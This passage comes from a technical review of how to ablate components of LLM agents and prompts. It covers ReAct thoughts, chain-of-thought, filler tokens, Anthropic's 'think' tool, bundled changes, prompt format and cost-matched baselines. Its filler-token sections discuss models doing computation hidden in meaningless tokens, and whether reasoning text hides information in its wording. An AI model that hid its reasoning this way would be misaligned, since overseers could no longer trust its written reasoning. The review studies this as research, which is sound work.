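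The benefit also depended on the model. With two smaller PaLM models, ReAct prompts did worst of the four methods on HotpotQA. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did best.

### Moved, reordered and placebo thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, returned to ALFWorld with newer models. They kept the game and the agent's code and changed only the examples in the prompt:

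- **Moved:** one long thought at the start of each example gathers up the content of all the others.
- **Moved, names removed:** the same thought, with phrases such as "the object" in place of particular objects and places.
- **Placebo:** every thought becomes "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- **Reversed:** the sentences within each thought appear in the opposite order.
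- **Failed actions:** the example includes two actions that don't work.
- **Failed actions, explained:** a thought after each failed action gives the reason for the failure.

The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus were tested on only 60, ten of each type, to save money. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
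|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Moved | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Moved, names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts has much influence on success. Their evidence about position is good for the GPT models, which all did 17 to 20 points better when the thoughts came first, while Claude Opus did slightly worse. But moving the thoughts also merged several into one, so the agent spent fewer turns on thinking, which may explain the gains.

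Their claim about content is much weaker. The placebo raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 36.6%, but that is a change from 14 successes to 22 in 60 games, and a simple test of two proportions gives *p* ≈ 0.11. The best-supported placebo result in the table contradicts their conclusion, since the placebo cut Claude Opus's successes from 34 to 18 (*p* ≈ 0.003).

The two moved versions differ only in whether the thought names particular objects and places. Removing the names lowered success for all four models, by between 3 and 11 points. No single drop is decisive, but drops in all four models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that content hardly matters. In a later version of the paper, the researchers suggest that thoughts with specific names give the model more useful information.

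The placebo isn't inert either. Prompt writers use sentences like "Take a deep breath" because they believe these improve answers, and Verma and colleagues call this one a widely used trick. It is also shorter than many of the thoughts it replaces. A neutral sentence of matching length, such as a remark about the weather, would have been a better control.

Finally, the Claude models were given a different prompt. They all scored zero with the original, so the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing extra. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success to 1%. It also conflicts with writing thoughts, so differences between Claude and the GPT models may partly reflect the instruction.

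### The agent without thoughts

Yao and colleagues tested a version that only deleted the thoughts, but the 2024 paper has no such version. Its closest equivalent uses a prompt with failed actions and no thoughts. GPT-4 succeeded 50% of the time with this prompt, more than twice its rate with ReAct. But the agent might have learned something from the failed actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing thoughts. Adding explanations to the failed actions is a cleaner test because only the thoughts change. It lowered success for all four models, by 23 points for Claude Opus.

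The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds the missing condition for most of the models. It also revises the ReAct score of GPT-3.5-Instruct from 44.7% to 50.7%. Its figures make it possible to separate the effects of form and content in each model's result.

| Model | No thoughts | Placebo | ReAct | Effect of form | Effect of content | Total |
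|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 30 | 27.6 | −4.3 | −2.4 | −6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 41 | 50.7 | −3.0 | +9.7 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 70.0 | 36.6 | 26.7 | −33.4 | −9.9 | −43.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 30 | 56.6 | −13.3 | +26.6 | +13.3 |

Every model scored lower with placebo thoughts than with no thoughts. Real thoughts scored higher than no thoughts for GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus, but not for the other two models. GPT-4 did at least as well with placebo thoughts as with real ones, but this finding is misleading because it did far worse with either than with no thoughts.

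Only three of these differences are clearly larger than chance would produce on so few games: the effect of content for Claude Opus, and the effect of form and the total effect for GPT-4. The confidence intervals that Bhambri and colleagues print are too narrow for the models that played 60 games, because their widths match samples of 100 games.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 produced some of the scores. The 2024 paper lists its version as 0613, but the 2025 paper assigns nearly the same row of scores to the older version 0314 and reports a new row for 0613. The placebo, reversed and explained-failure scores are identical in the two rows. That could be coincidence, but if the placebo score came from the older model, the split for GPT-4 would be wrong. The 43-point loss from ReAct doesn't depend on the placebo score.

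Nobody has shown why thoughts hurt GPT-4 so much. Bhambri and colleagues found that the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time with GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They take this as a sign that models can't put their thoughts into practice, but they give no rate of invalid actions for agents without thoughts. Formatting errors could also explain the drop. GPT-4o scored zero in every version of the experiment because it mixed its actions with justifications that the game couldn't parse. If GPT-4 did this more often when its examples contained thoughts, the drop would be due more to the scaffold's parser than to the model's planning. An easy way to check would be to count parsing errors in the logs of both versions.

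Bhambri and colleagues repeated most of the tests on WebShop, but no version succeeded more than 9% of the time, compared with 40% for ReAct in the original study. GPT-4 succeeded 8% of the time without thoughts and 4% with them, a difference of two purchases out of 50. These success rates are too close to zero to show whether thoughts help.

The removal results for ALFWorld show that ReAct's benefit doesn't carry over from model to model. Yao and colleagues found a large gain with PaLM, and there is no good reason to doubt it, but GPT-4 succeeded less than half as often with ReAct as without it.

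### Examples from other task types

The result in the 2024 paper that looks strongest comes from changing the examples in the prompt. ReAct's prompt normally contains two examples of the same task type as the game being played. In some versions, Verma and colleagues replaced object names with synonyms, changed the goal and added pointless repeated actions, or showed only the shortest route to success. In others, they gave one example of each of the six task types, or took one or both of the two examples from a different type.

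| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Changed goal | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| All six types | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

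When both examples came from another task type, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time. Similarity between the examples and the task explains much of ReAct's success rate, and Verma and colleagues took this result as proof that it is the true source of ReAct's performance. But similarity can't explain the gap that Yao and colleagues reported between agents with and without thoughts, because both had the same examples.

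Testing whether the benefit of thoughts depends on similar examples requires four scores: with and without thoughts, each with examples from the same type and from another type. The 2025 paper has three of them, but nobody reported the score without thoughts and with examples from another type. Bhambri and colleagues did test GPT-3.5-Turbo with the thoughts moved to the start. Its success fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another type, so similar examples evidently matter wherever the thoughts are placed.

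The collapse may also be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. The prompt for the GPT models contains no list of commands, so an agent learns the game's commands from its examples. For tasks that involved heating something, both replacement examples showed an agent only putting an object somewhere. An agent that has never seen the command for heating has to guess it, and might guess wrong however well it reasons. Supplying the list of commands in every version would remove this confound.

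The synonym test is more obviously flawed because automatic word replacement garbled its prompt. In the version that Verma and colleagues print, replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" turned the command "open" into "oballpointpen", and a similar replacement turned "potatoes" into "saucepanatoes". An agent that copied its example would have sent the game a command that doesn't exist. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 27.6% to 1.6% is therefore poor evidence that it can't handle synonyms.

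One matching example was enough for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus, and a prompt with one example of each of the six task types did about as well as a prompt with two matching examples. A designer can therefore use the same prompt for every task, so the practical lesson is milder than the paper's conclusion.

### Worked examples with bad reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting is simpler than ReAct because it involves no actions. The prompt contains questions with worked solutions, or just an instruction to think step by step, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The worked solutions could help by teaching the model how to reason, or merely by showing it that it should write out steps.

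*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by making the reasoning in the example solutions invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one computes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. It still uses the question's numbers and topic and reaches the right answer, but its steps don't support that answer.

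Another control shuffled the steps, so that later ones came before the facts they depended on. A further control kept the steps in a sensible order but replaced the numbers and the story with irrelevant ones, so that a question about chocolates got a solution about hair length. The table gives accuracy in percent on 800 questions from GSM8K, the set of school math problems that Liu also used.

| Model | No reasoning in examples | Valid reasoning | Invalid steps | Shuffled | Irrelevant |
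|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

With text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, examples with invalid reasoning kept 81% of the accuracy that valid ones gave. Wang and colleagues concluded that valid reasoning in the examples matters only a little. But the model reached 15.4% accuracy with examples that contained no reasoning. The invalid examples kept 73% of the gain over that baseline, and the other 27% depended on valid steps.

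The loss isn't due to chance. On 196 questions, the model answered correctly with only one of the two prompts, and that was the prompt with valid examples 134 times and the one with invalid examples 62 times. Wang and colleagues cite the 62 as evidence that validity and performance have no strong connection, but a ratio of more than two to one in favour of valid reasoning suggests otherwise. Even so, the model usually wrote sound reasoning after reading unsound examples. It already had most of the ability, and the examples mainly prompted it to use that ability.

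The irrelevant examples barely helped text-davinci-003 and PaLM, and with text-davinci-002 they did worse than examples without reasoning. In 15 of 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues checked, the model had copied the pattern and written reasoning about something other than the question. Irrelevant text is therefore a poor placebo, because it teaches the model to ignore the task. These examples also ended in wrong answers, since the researchers had changed the numbers, so the control can't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of error.

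By contrast, Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on chain-of-thought data for both kinds of task in the study, scored about 64% with every kind of reasoning in the examples, including the irrelevant kind, and 21.8% with none. Its gain came entirely from the form of the examples. Any worked solution made it write steps, and training had already taught it what the steps should contain.

### Filler in place of reasoning

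Wang and colleagues changed the examples a model reads. Whether a model uses the reasoning it writes is a separate question. A chain of thought might help even if its words meant nothing, because each token a model reads or writes gives it some extra computation before the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They first let the model write its reasoning, then changed it and asked for the answer. Each change isolates something different:

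- Replacing the reasoning with dots keeps the extra tokens but removes the content. Dots didn't raise accuracy on any benchmark, whatever their number, and slightly lowered it on some.
- Paraphrasing keeps the content but changes the wording. Accuracy stayed similar, which counts against the idea that the model hides useful information in its choice of words.
- Cutting the reasoning short, or inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, tests whether the answer depends on the steps. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, cutting out the reasoning changed more than 60% of answers. On three science benchmarks it changed fewer than 10%.

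A component's content can affect the answers without affecting the score. Chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, yet answers on LogiQA depended more on the reasoning than answers on any other benchmark except AQuA. The reasoning changed many answers, but it replaced right answers with wrong ones about as often as the reverse. An ablation that reports only the average score would make such a component appear to have little effect.

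Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use the extra computation that dots provide, so the earlier null result reflected the models of the time and not a limit of the technology. They trained a small model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With dots before the answer, it reached 100% accuracy. Without them it failed, even after five times as many training steps. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also contained worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. It didn't learn to use them from ordinary solutions, in which each step builds on the last.

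A filler control can isolate the effect of extra parallel computation, but not of extra sequential computation. When a model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes input, and the next step can build on it. Filler dots carry no result, so they give the model more room for parallel work but don't let it carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps. If dots fail to match a chain of thought, the difference could still be due to sequential computation, which only meaningful text makes possible.

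Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on math problems it had to answer immediately rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as a sequence of numbers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in open-weight models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. But Qwen 3 480B improved only slightly on a letter puzzle and did not improve on addition.

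Brauer and colleagues have good evidence that the filler positions held part of the calculation, and that filler doesn't merely signal to the model that the question deserves care. They copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from one addition problem into another that shared one of its two numbers. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time, and that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers.

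Dots are therefore no longer a reliable placebo for at least some models and tasks. If filler scores as well as the full component, the component's content may be useless, or the model may have done the same work without writing it out. The type and position of the filler can also affect the result. With DeepSeek V3, scrambled sequences scored about 10 points lower than dots or ordered counting on one task, and filler placed before the question gave no benefit.

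Researchers can avoid the problem by using less filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single ellipsis, following earlier evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. This leaves the model little room for hidden computation, but because the ellipsis is shorter than the reasoning it replaces, it removes the extra computation along with the content, much as plain deletion does. Running both this control and length-matched filler would show how much of the difference comes from length.

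The same caution applies to repeating the ALFWorld placebo test today, because a meaningless thought between an observation and an action is filler that some current models might use to plan. Brauer and colleagues showed examples with filler to Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts, and on those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

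### What chain-of-thought prompts still add

For models that don't reason unless prompted to, the benefit of chain of thought depends heavily on the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in math and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Earlier results from Lanham and colleagues fit this pattern. Chain of thought added 15 points on algebra problems, but on the other seven benchmarks its effect ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4.

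Many current models reason before they answer without being told to. For them, a step-by-step prompt duplicates what training already supplies, like the second of two search tools that do the same job. Its leave-one-out effect could then be close to zero, even though reasoning itself raises scores a great deal. Flan-PaLM is a partial precedent, since training had made the content of its worked examples irrelevant. But it still needed some worked solution to trigger its reasoning, and a model that reasons by default may not need even that.

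There is little direct evidence on what a chain-of-thought prompt adds to a model trained to reason before answering. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* dates from 2024, before most developers trained their models this way. Brauer and colleagues tested a reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, but suppressed its reasoning to isolate the effect of the filler. Their experiments show what the model can do without written reasoning, but not what a prompt adds when the reasoning is on.

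An ablation of such a prompt therefore has to state which baseline it uses. If the developer turns off the model's own reasoning for the baseline, the template gets credit for an ability the model already has. The useful comparison leaves the reasoning on and removes only the template. A third version, with a neutral instruction of the same length in place of the template, would show whether any remaining gain comes from the request to think step by step or from having an extra instruction in the prompt.

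## Separating changes that were introduced together

Bundling means introducing several changes under one name, such as a planner that comes with its own instructions, a worked example and a new output format. If the score rises, people tend to credit the planner with the whole gain.

An ablation usually removes the whole bundle of changes too. When Fan and colleagues turned off planning in their coding agent, they removed the planning tool, its instructions, the reminders, and the text that put the current plan back into the prompt. They therefore attribute the result to that particular planning scaffold, not to planning as a way of reasoning.

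### The "think" tool

Anthropic's *The "think" tool*, a post from March 2025, describes a tool that only records what the model writes in it, without fetching information or changing the environment. Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow a long written policy. The benchmark's airline part has 50 tasks.

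In its post, Anthropic reports that the tool and an "optimized prompt" together raised the success rate from 0.370 to 0.570. The prompt tells the model to list the rules that apply, check for missing information and verify that the planned action complies with the policy. It also includes two worked examples that restate and apply some of the airline's rules, such as how many free bags each class of member gets and how many gift cards a customer can use.

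The post's results table gives different scores from its text. Arranged by what the agent had, the table's scores are:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the tool** | 0.332 | not tested |
| **With the tool** | 0.404 | 0.584 |

The gain in the table is 0.252, while the text reports a gain of 0.200, from 0.370 to 0.570. The table's single-trial scores are all multiples of 1/250, as five trials of 50 tasks would produce. Neither 0.370 nor 0.570 is such a multiple, so the text's figures probably come from a different set of runs. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy.

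The score for the tool alone, 0.404, appears only in the table. The text gives only the starting and final scores, so its gain of 0.200 can't be divided among the changes. Subtracting the text's baseline from 0.404 would credit the tool with a gain of 0.034, less than half the 0.072 that the table supports.

Even the table's gain can't be divided properly without the missing score. If the prompt alone would score *x*, the tool's Shapley value is (0.656 − *x*)/2 and the prompt's is (*x* − 0.152)/2. Three possible values of *x* give very different answers:

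| Score with the prompt alone | Tool's credit | Prompt's credit | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.332 | 0.162 | 0.090 | The prompt does nothing without the tool |
| 0.512 | 0.072 | 0.180 | The two effects add up |
| 0.584 | 0.036 | 0.216 | The tool adds nothing to the prompt |

The tool's share of the credit for the gain could be anywhere from 14% to 64%, even assuming that the prompt alone would score no lower than the baseline and no higher than the combination. The prompt alone could plausibly score as high as the combination, since a worked example of the baggage rules could help a model without a dedicated place to think. To test this, Anthropic would have had to reword the prompt to ask for the same checks without mentioning the tool.

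The comparison with extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning mode, has the same gap. Extended thinking scored 0.412, about the same as the tool alone. Anthropic concluded that the tool with the optimized prompt did significantly better than extended thinking, but only the tool had the benefit of the prompt. (Anthropic has since recommended extended thinking over the tool in most cases.)

The prompt also seems to account for the gain in reliability. The baseline agent and the agent with the tool alone each solved five of the 50 tasks in all five trials. With the prompt added, the number rose to 17. In the benchmark's retail part, however, where Anthropic reported no optimized prompt, the agent with the tool alone kept its small lead over the baseline, scoring 0.812 against 0.783 on single trials and 0.626 against 0.583 for success in all five.

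Faults in the benchmark make the airline result even harder to interpret. According to *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. A prompt that happens to state the interpretation of an ambiguous rule used in the answer key could raise the score without improving the agent's reasoning.

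Anthropic's test on SWE-bench came closer to isolating the tool's effect. It compared 30 samples with a similar tool to 144 without, and found that the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average (*p* < 0.001), which is good evidence of a small effect. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so each sample was probably a full pass through the benchmark rather than a single task.

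But even this tool's description includes advice to brainstorm several ways of fixing a bug and assess which is simplest. Anthropic could have tested a third configuration with that advice in the system prompt and no tool. It also doesn't say whether the two groups of runs were otherwise identical, and their unequal sizes suggest that it may have reused runs made for other purposes.

### Bundles inside controlled experiments

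*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a similar scratchpad by removing it from an agent that solves visual puzzles. The share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, while the cost fell by 32%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the scratchpad helped by giving the model a private space or just by making it write more.

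The model without any scaffold solved 15.50%, so the agent kept most of its advantage without the scratchpad. The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to splitting up the work, giving the agent's parts specialised roles, and checking answers by running code. Removing the scratchpad can't show how much each of these three contributed.

Bundling can also occur in an experiment designed to prevent it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The plan was to give every scaffold the same tools, but the ReAct scaffold kept its default web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor instead.

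The largest gap, 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, is between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, which used different tools from ReAct. (The gap is 14 points if runs that crashed because of a software fault count as failures.) Starace acknowledges that the gap could come from the control loop, the tools or both. Comparing the other two scaffolds avoids this problem, since their tools were identical.

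### Prompt format as a hidden component

A new component often changes the prompt's layout or the required answer format. These changes can affect the score, but developers may not list them because they don't alter the meaning of the task.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much prompt formatting alone can change scores. The experiments varied only separators, spacing, capitalisation and the numbering of options, and kept the same worked examples in the same order. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest difference for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

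The best format for one model wasn't reliably good for another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. Using the same format for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Later work traced much of this sensitivity to how answers were scored. Researchers often scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the options, without letting it write an answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They let the models answer freely and had another model judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

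With probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores that far apart can't have such a small standard deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

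A good answer-matching program can work as well as a judge. On MATH, where the program recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, both the program and the judge gave stable results. This suggests that some of the variation Sclar and colleagues measured also came from scoring, since they relied on option probabilities and on exact matches with the start of the output.

Format may still matter, however. In Hua and colleagues' study, people checked a sample of Gemma-2's answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that only 52% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

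A component can also get credit for merely fixing a formatting problem. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) studied routers, which choose how a question passes through a model's layers. An earlier prompt asked for the answer in a box and showed the placeholder "ANSWER", which models sometimes copied instead of answering. A router could have raised the score just by stopping this copying. The researchers removed the problem before testing, so that a router could raise the score only by choosing better routes.

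Recent models are still somewhat sensitive to how a prompt is written. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) tested three reasoning models with prompts that varied in wording, detail, layout and answer format, averaging eight runs for each prompt. Standard deviations between prompts ranged from 0.31 to 1.91 points. At the top of that range, two randomly chosen prompts would typically differ by about 2.7 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that meaning-preserving edits can lower average performance by up to about 21%, and that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU by about 2%.

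With a strong model and sound scoring, format is unlikely to explain a 20-point gain. But it could plausibly explain a two-point gain, about the size of the effect Anthropic reported for its tool on SWE-bench.

### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

The most thorough attempt to separate the effects of scaffold and format concerns safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and refusal (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones). Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. Most of the excluded responses (2,000) came from the wrong version of Gemini.

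| Configuration | Safe responses (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9 | – |
| ReAct with three simple local tools | 75.1 | −0.8 |
| Agent with a critic | 75.0 | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6 | −7.3 |

The first two changes fall within the two-point margin that Gringras chose in advance as too small to matter. Only map-reduce falls outside it. This method splits a question into sub-questions, has workers answer them separately and then combines the answers.

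Three of the four benchmarks use multiple choice, and splitting a question usually removed its answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained option markers when they reached the splitting step. The markers appeared in none of the first workers' inputs and in at most 4% of the other workers' inputs. Only the final step received the full question again. Map-reduce therefore changed both the control loop and the question format.

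Gringras tested this by putting the options back into every worker's prompt, using 200 bias and truthfulness questions and five models. Across the models, map-reduce had lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. These figures only approximate the effect of the missing options, because the new prompt also told workers to consider the options and the test was a separate run.

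A further experiment tested two question formats, each with and without a scaffold, and so filled all four cells of the kind of table that Anthropic left incomplete. Five models answered 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The scaffold made three calls with the full question and a fourth to combine the answers. The table shows how many of the 1,100 answers in each cell were safe or correct.

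| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question** | 772 | 843 |
| **Four calls, full question** | 772 | 837 |

The extra calls had almost no effect within either format, while the open-ended format added about six points on average. That average includes a 19.6-point increase in the sycophancy score and a 9.2-point drop in MMLU accuracy. The scoring method also changed with the format, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole method of measurement, not to a change in the models' underlying safety.

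Starace summarises the study as finding small scaffold effects once evaluation format is held constant. That is accurate for the four-call scaffold, but it never splits the question, so its results can't show what effect map-reduce would have with the format unchanged.

Some effects on individual models and question types were also much larger than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the pooled change was only 0.4 points. The critic lowered accuracy by about 17 points on bias questions whose answer was in the passage, and slightly raised it on those where the right answer was that the passage doesn't say.

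The critic adds both an extra agent and an instruction to look for unsafe or biased answers. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the extra calls, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they asked for a review. Compared with the mildest instructions, the most aggressive ones lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias benchmark, by between 1 and 22.6 points, but raised it on the truthfulness benchmark, by 1 to 12 points.

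Gringras concludes that the effect comes from the instructions, not the number of calls. The bias questions provide good evidence for this, since the mildest chain scored within four points of a direct question for every model. But on the truthfulness questions, the mildest chain raised Llama 4's score from 69.0% to 79.3%, more than half of its total 18.7-point gain. For that model, the extra calls, or the mild instructions that came with them, mattered at least as much as the stronger wording.

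### One arm for each change

Evaluators can avoid bundling by running one arm for each change that can be separated and publishing a complete list of the differences between the arms. For the "think" tool, four arms would fill in the two-by-two table. A fifth could keep the prompt's general instructions but drop its examples, and a sixth could use examples from another business, which would show how to check a rule without restating the airline's policy.

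The diff has to cover everything the model receives, including the input to every call made inside the scaffold. In Gringras's main experiment, the benchmark questions were the same in every arm, and the missing options showed up only in the workers' inputs. A useful diff also includes tool descriptions, output limits, sampling settings, rules for retrying and stopping, and the program that extracts the answer. Comparing saved requests automatically is safer than relying on a developer's memory. It could also have revealed the different tools in Starace's ReAct arm before the full run.

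Some differences between experimental arms lie outside the prompt. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) checks experiments for changes in the model, the tasks and two layers of the scaffold, and records who answers the agent's questions during a run. If a person gives helpful answers in only one arm, those answers can account for much of the gain that seems to come from the new component.

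Some changes that were introduced together can't be tested separately. A model needs some description of a tool to call it, just as Liu's agents needed the submission command that came with the tools block. In such cases the write-up should credit the result to the whole package and name its contents. *MedicalHarness* (2026) deliberately takes this approach, comparing scaffolds as released and treating their prompts, tool formats and stopping rules as part of each. A hospital choosing between finished products can use that comparison directly, but a developer who wants to copy one feature of the highest-scoring scaffold still has to test that feature separately.

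## Comparing configurations at equal cost

Reflection, debate, planning and retries usually make an agent use more tokens or attempts, which can raise a score by itself. Even if each change is tested in its own arm, an evaluator still has to check how many tokens and attempts each arm uses.

Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks, and its developer adds a reflection component. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a critique of its work and tries again, up to three attempts in all. A perfect checker stops it at the first success. The score rises to 70%. Now suppose the agent gets the same checker and the same three attempts but writes no critiques. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the agent succeeds 78.4% of the time. Retries alone would therefore add 38.4 points, more than the 30 points that reflection seemed to add.

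The evaluator has to measure this baseline, not just calculate it, because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An agent that solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 40%, but three tries per task raise its score only to 49.6%. In that case, if adding a reflection component raised the score to 70%, the component would account for most of the gain.

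When no checker is available, the usual baseline is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer becomes the final one.

### What to hold equal

"Equal cost" can mean several things, and each favours a different kind of configuration.

| Matched by | What the match ignores | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How much work goes into each attempt | Long attempts with many calls |
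| Calls | How much the model reads and writes per call | Long prompts and long answers |
| Total tokens | That rereading old text is cheaper than writing new text | Short histories and few agents |
| Money | How much computation the money buys | Cheap models and discounted cached input |

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) tested a debate in which five copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's, for three rounds in total. The self-consistency baseline gets 5 answers if it is matched to the debate on number of agents, 15 if matched on number of calls, and about 22 if matched on total tokens.

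A debate with *K* agents and *T* rounds uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* single answers, where *r* is the fraction of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. *KT* is the number of calls, and the second term accounts for the tokens agents read from the other agents' latest answers. For this debate the formula gives 15 + 40*r*, which could be between 15 and 55.

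Matching total tokens can put teams of agents at a disadvantage. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalized a team for duplicated prompts. The study instead matches the number of tokens written by all agents combined, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. Starace also relies on output tokens, because providers count cached input differently.

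Measuring cost in money accounts for the price of each kind of token, but prices change, and a result reported for a cheap model may depend on an expensive one. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) raised the success rate of a small Qwen model from 25.0% to 58.3% on 36 tasks by putting the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 in charge as manager. One of the study's baselines gives the single agent up to eight tries and stops it when the benchmark's grader reports a success. This favors the single agent in one way, since a deployed agent can't consult the grader, but the baseline doesn't include the manager's abilities or its cost. Running Opus alone for the same money would include both.

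No two designs will match on every measure, and they seldom have to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-sided rule. To credit a component with a gain, the evaluator needs a baseline that uses at least as many resources as the full system. To rule out a gain, the evaluator needs a baseline that uses no more resources than the full system and scores at least as well. If a baseline uses fewer resources and scores lower, the comparison is inconclusive.

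### Retries and self-correction

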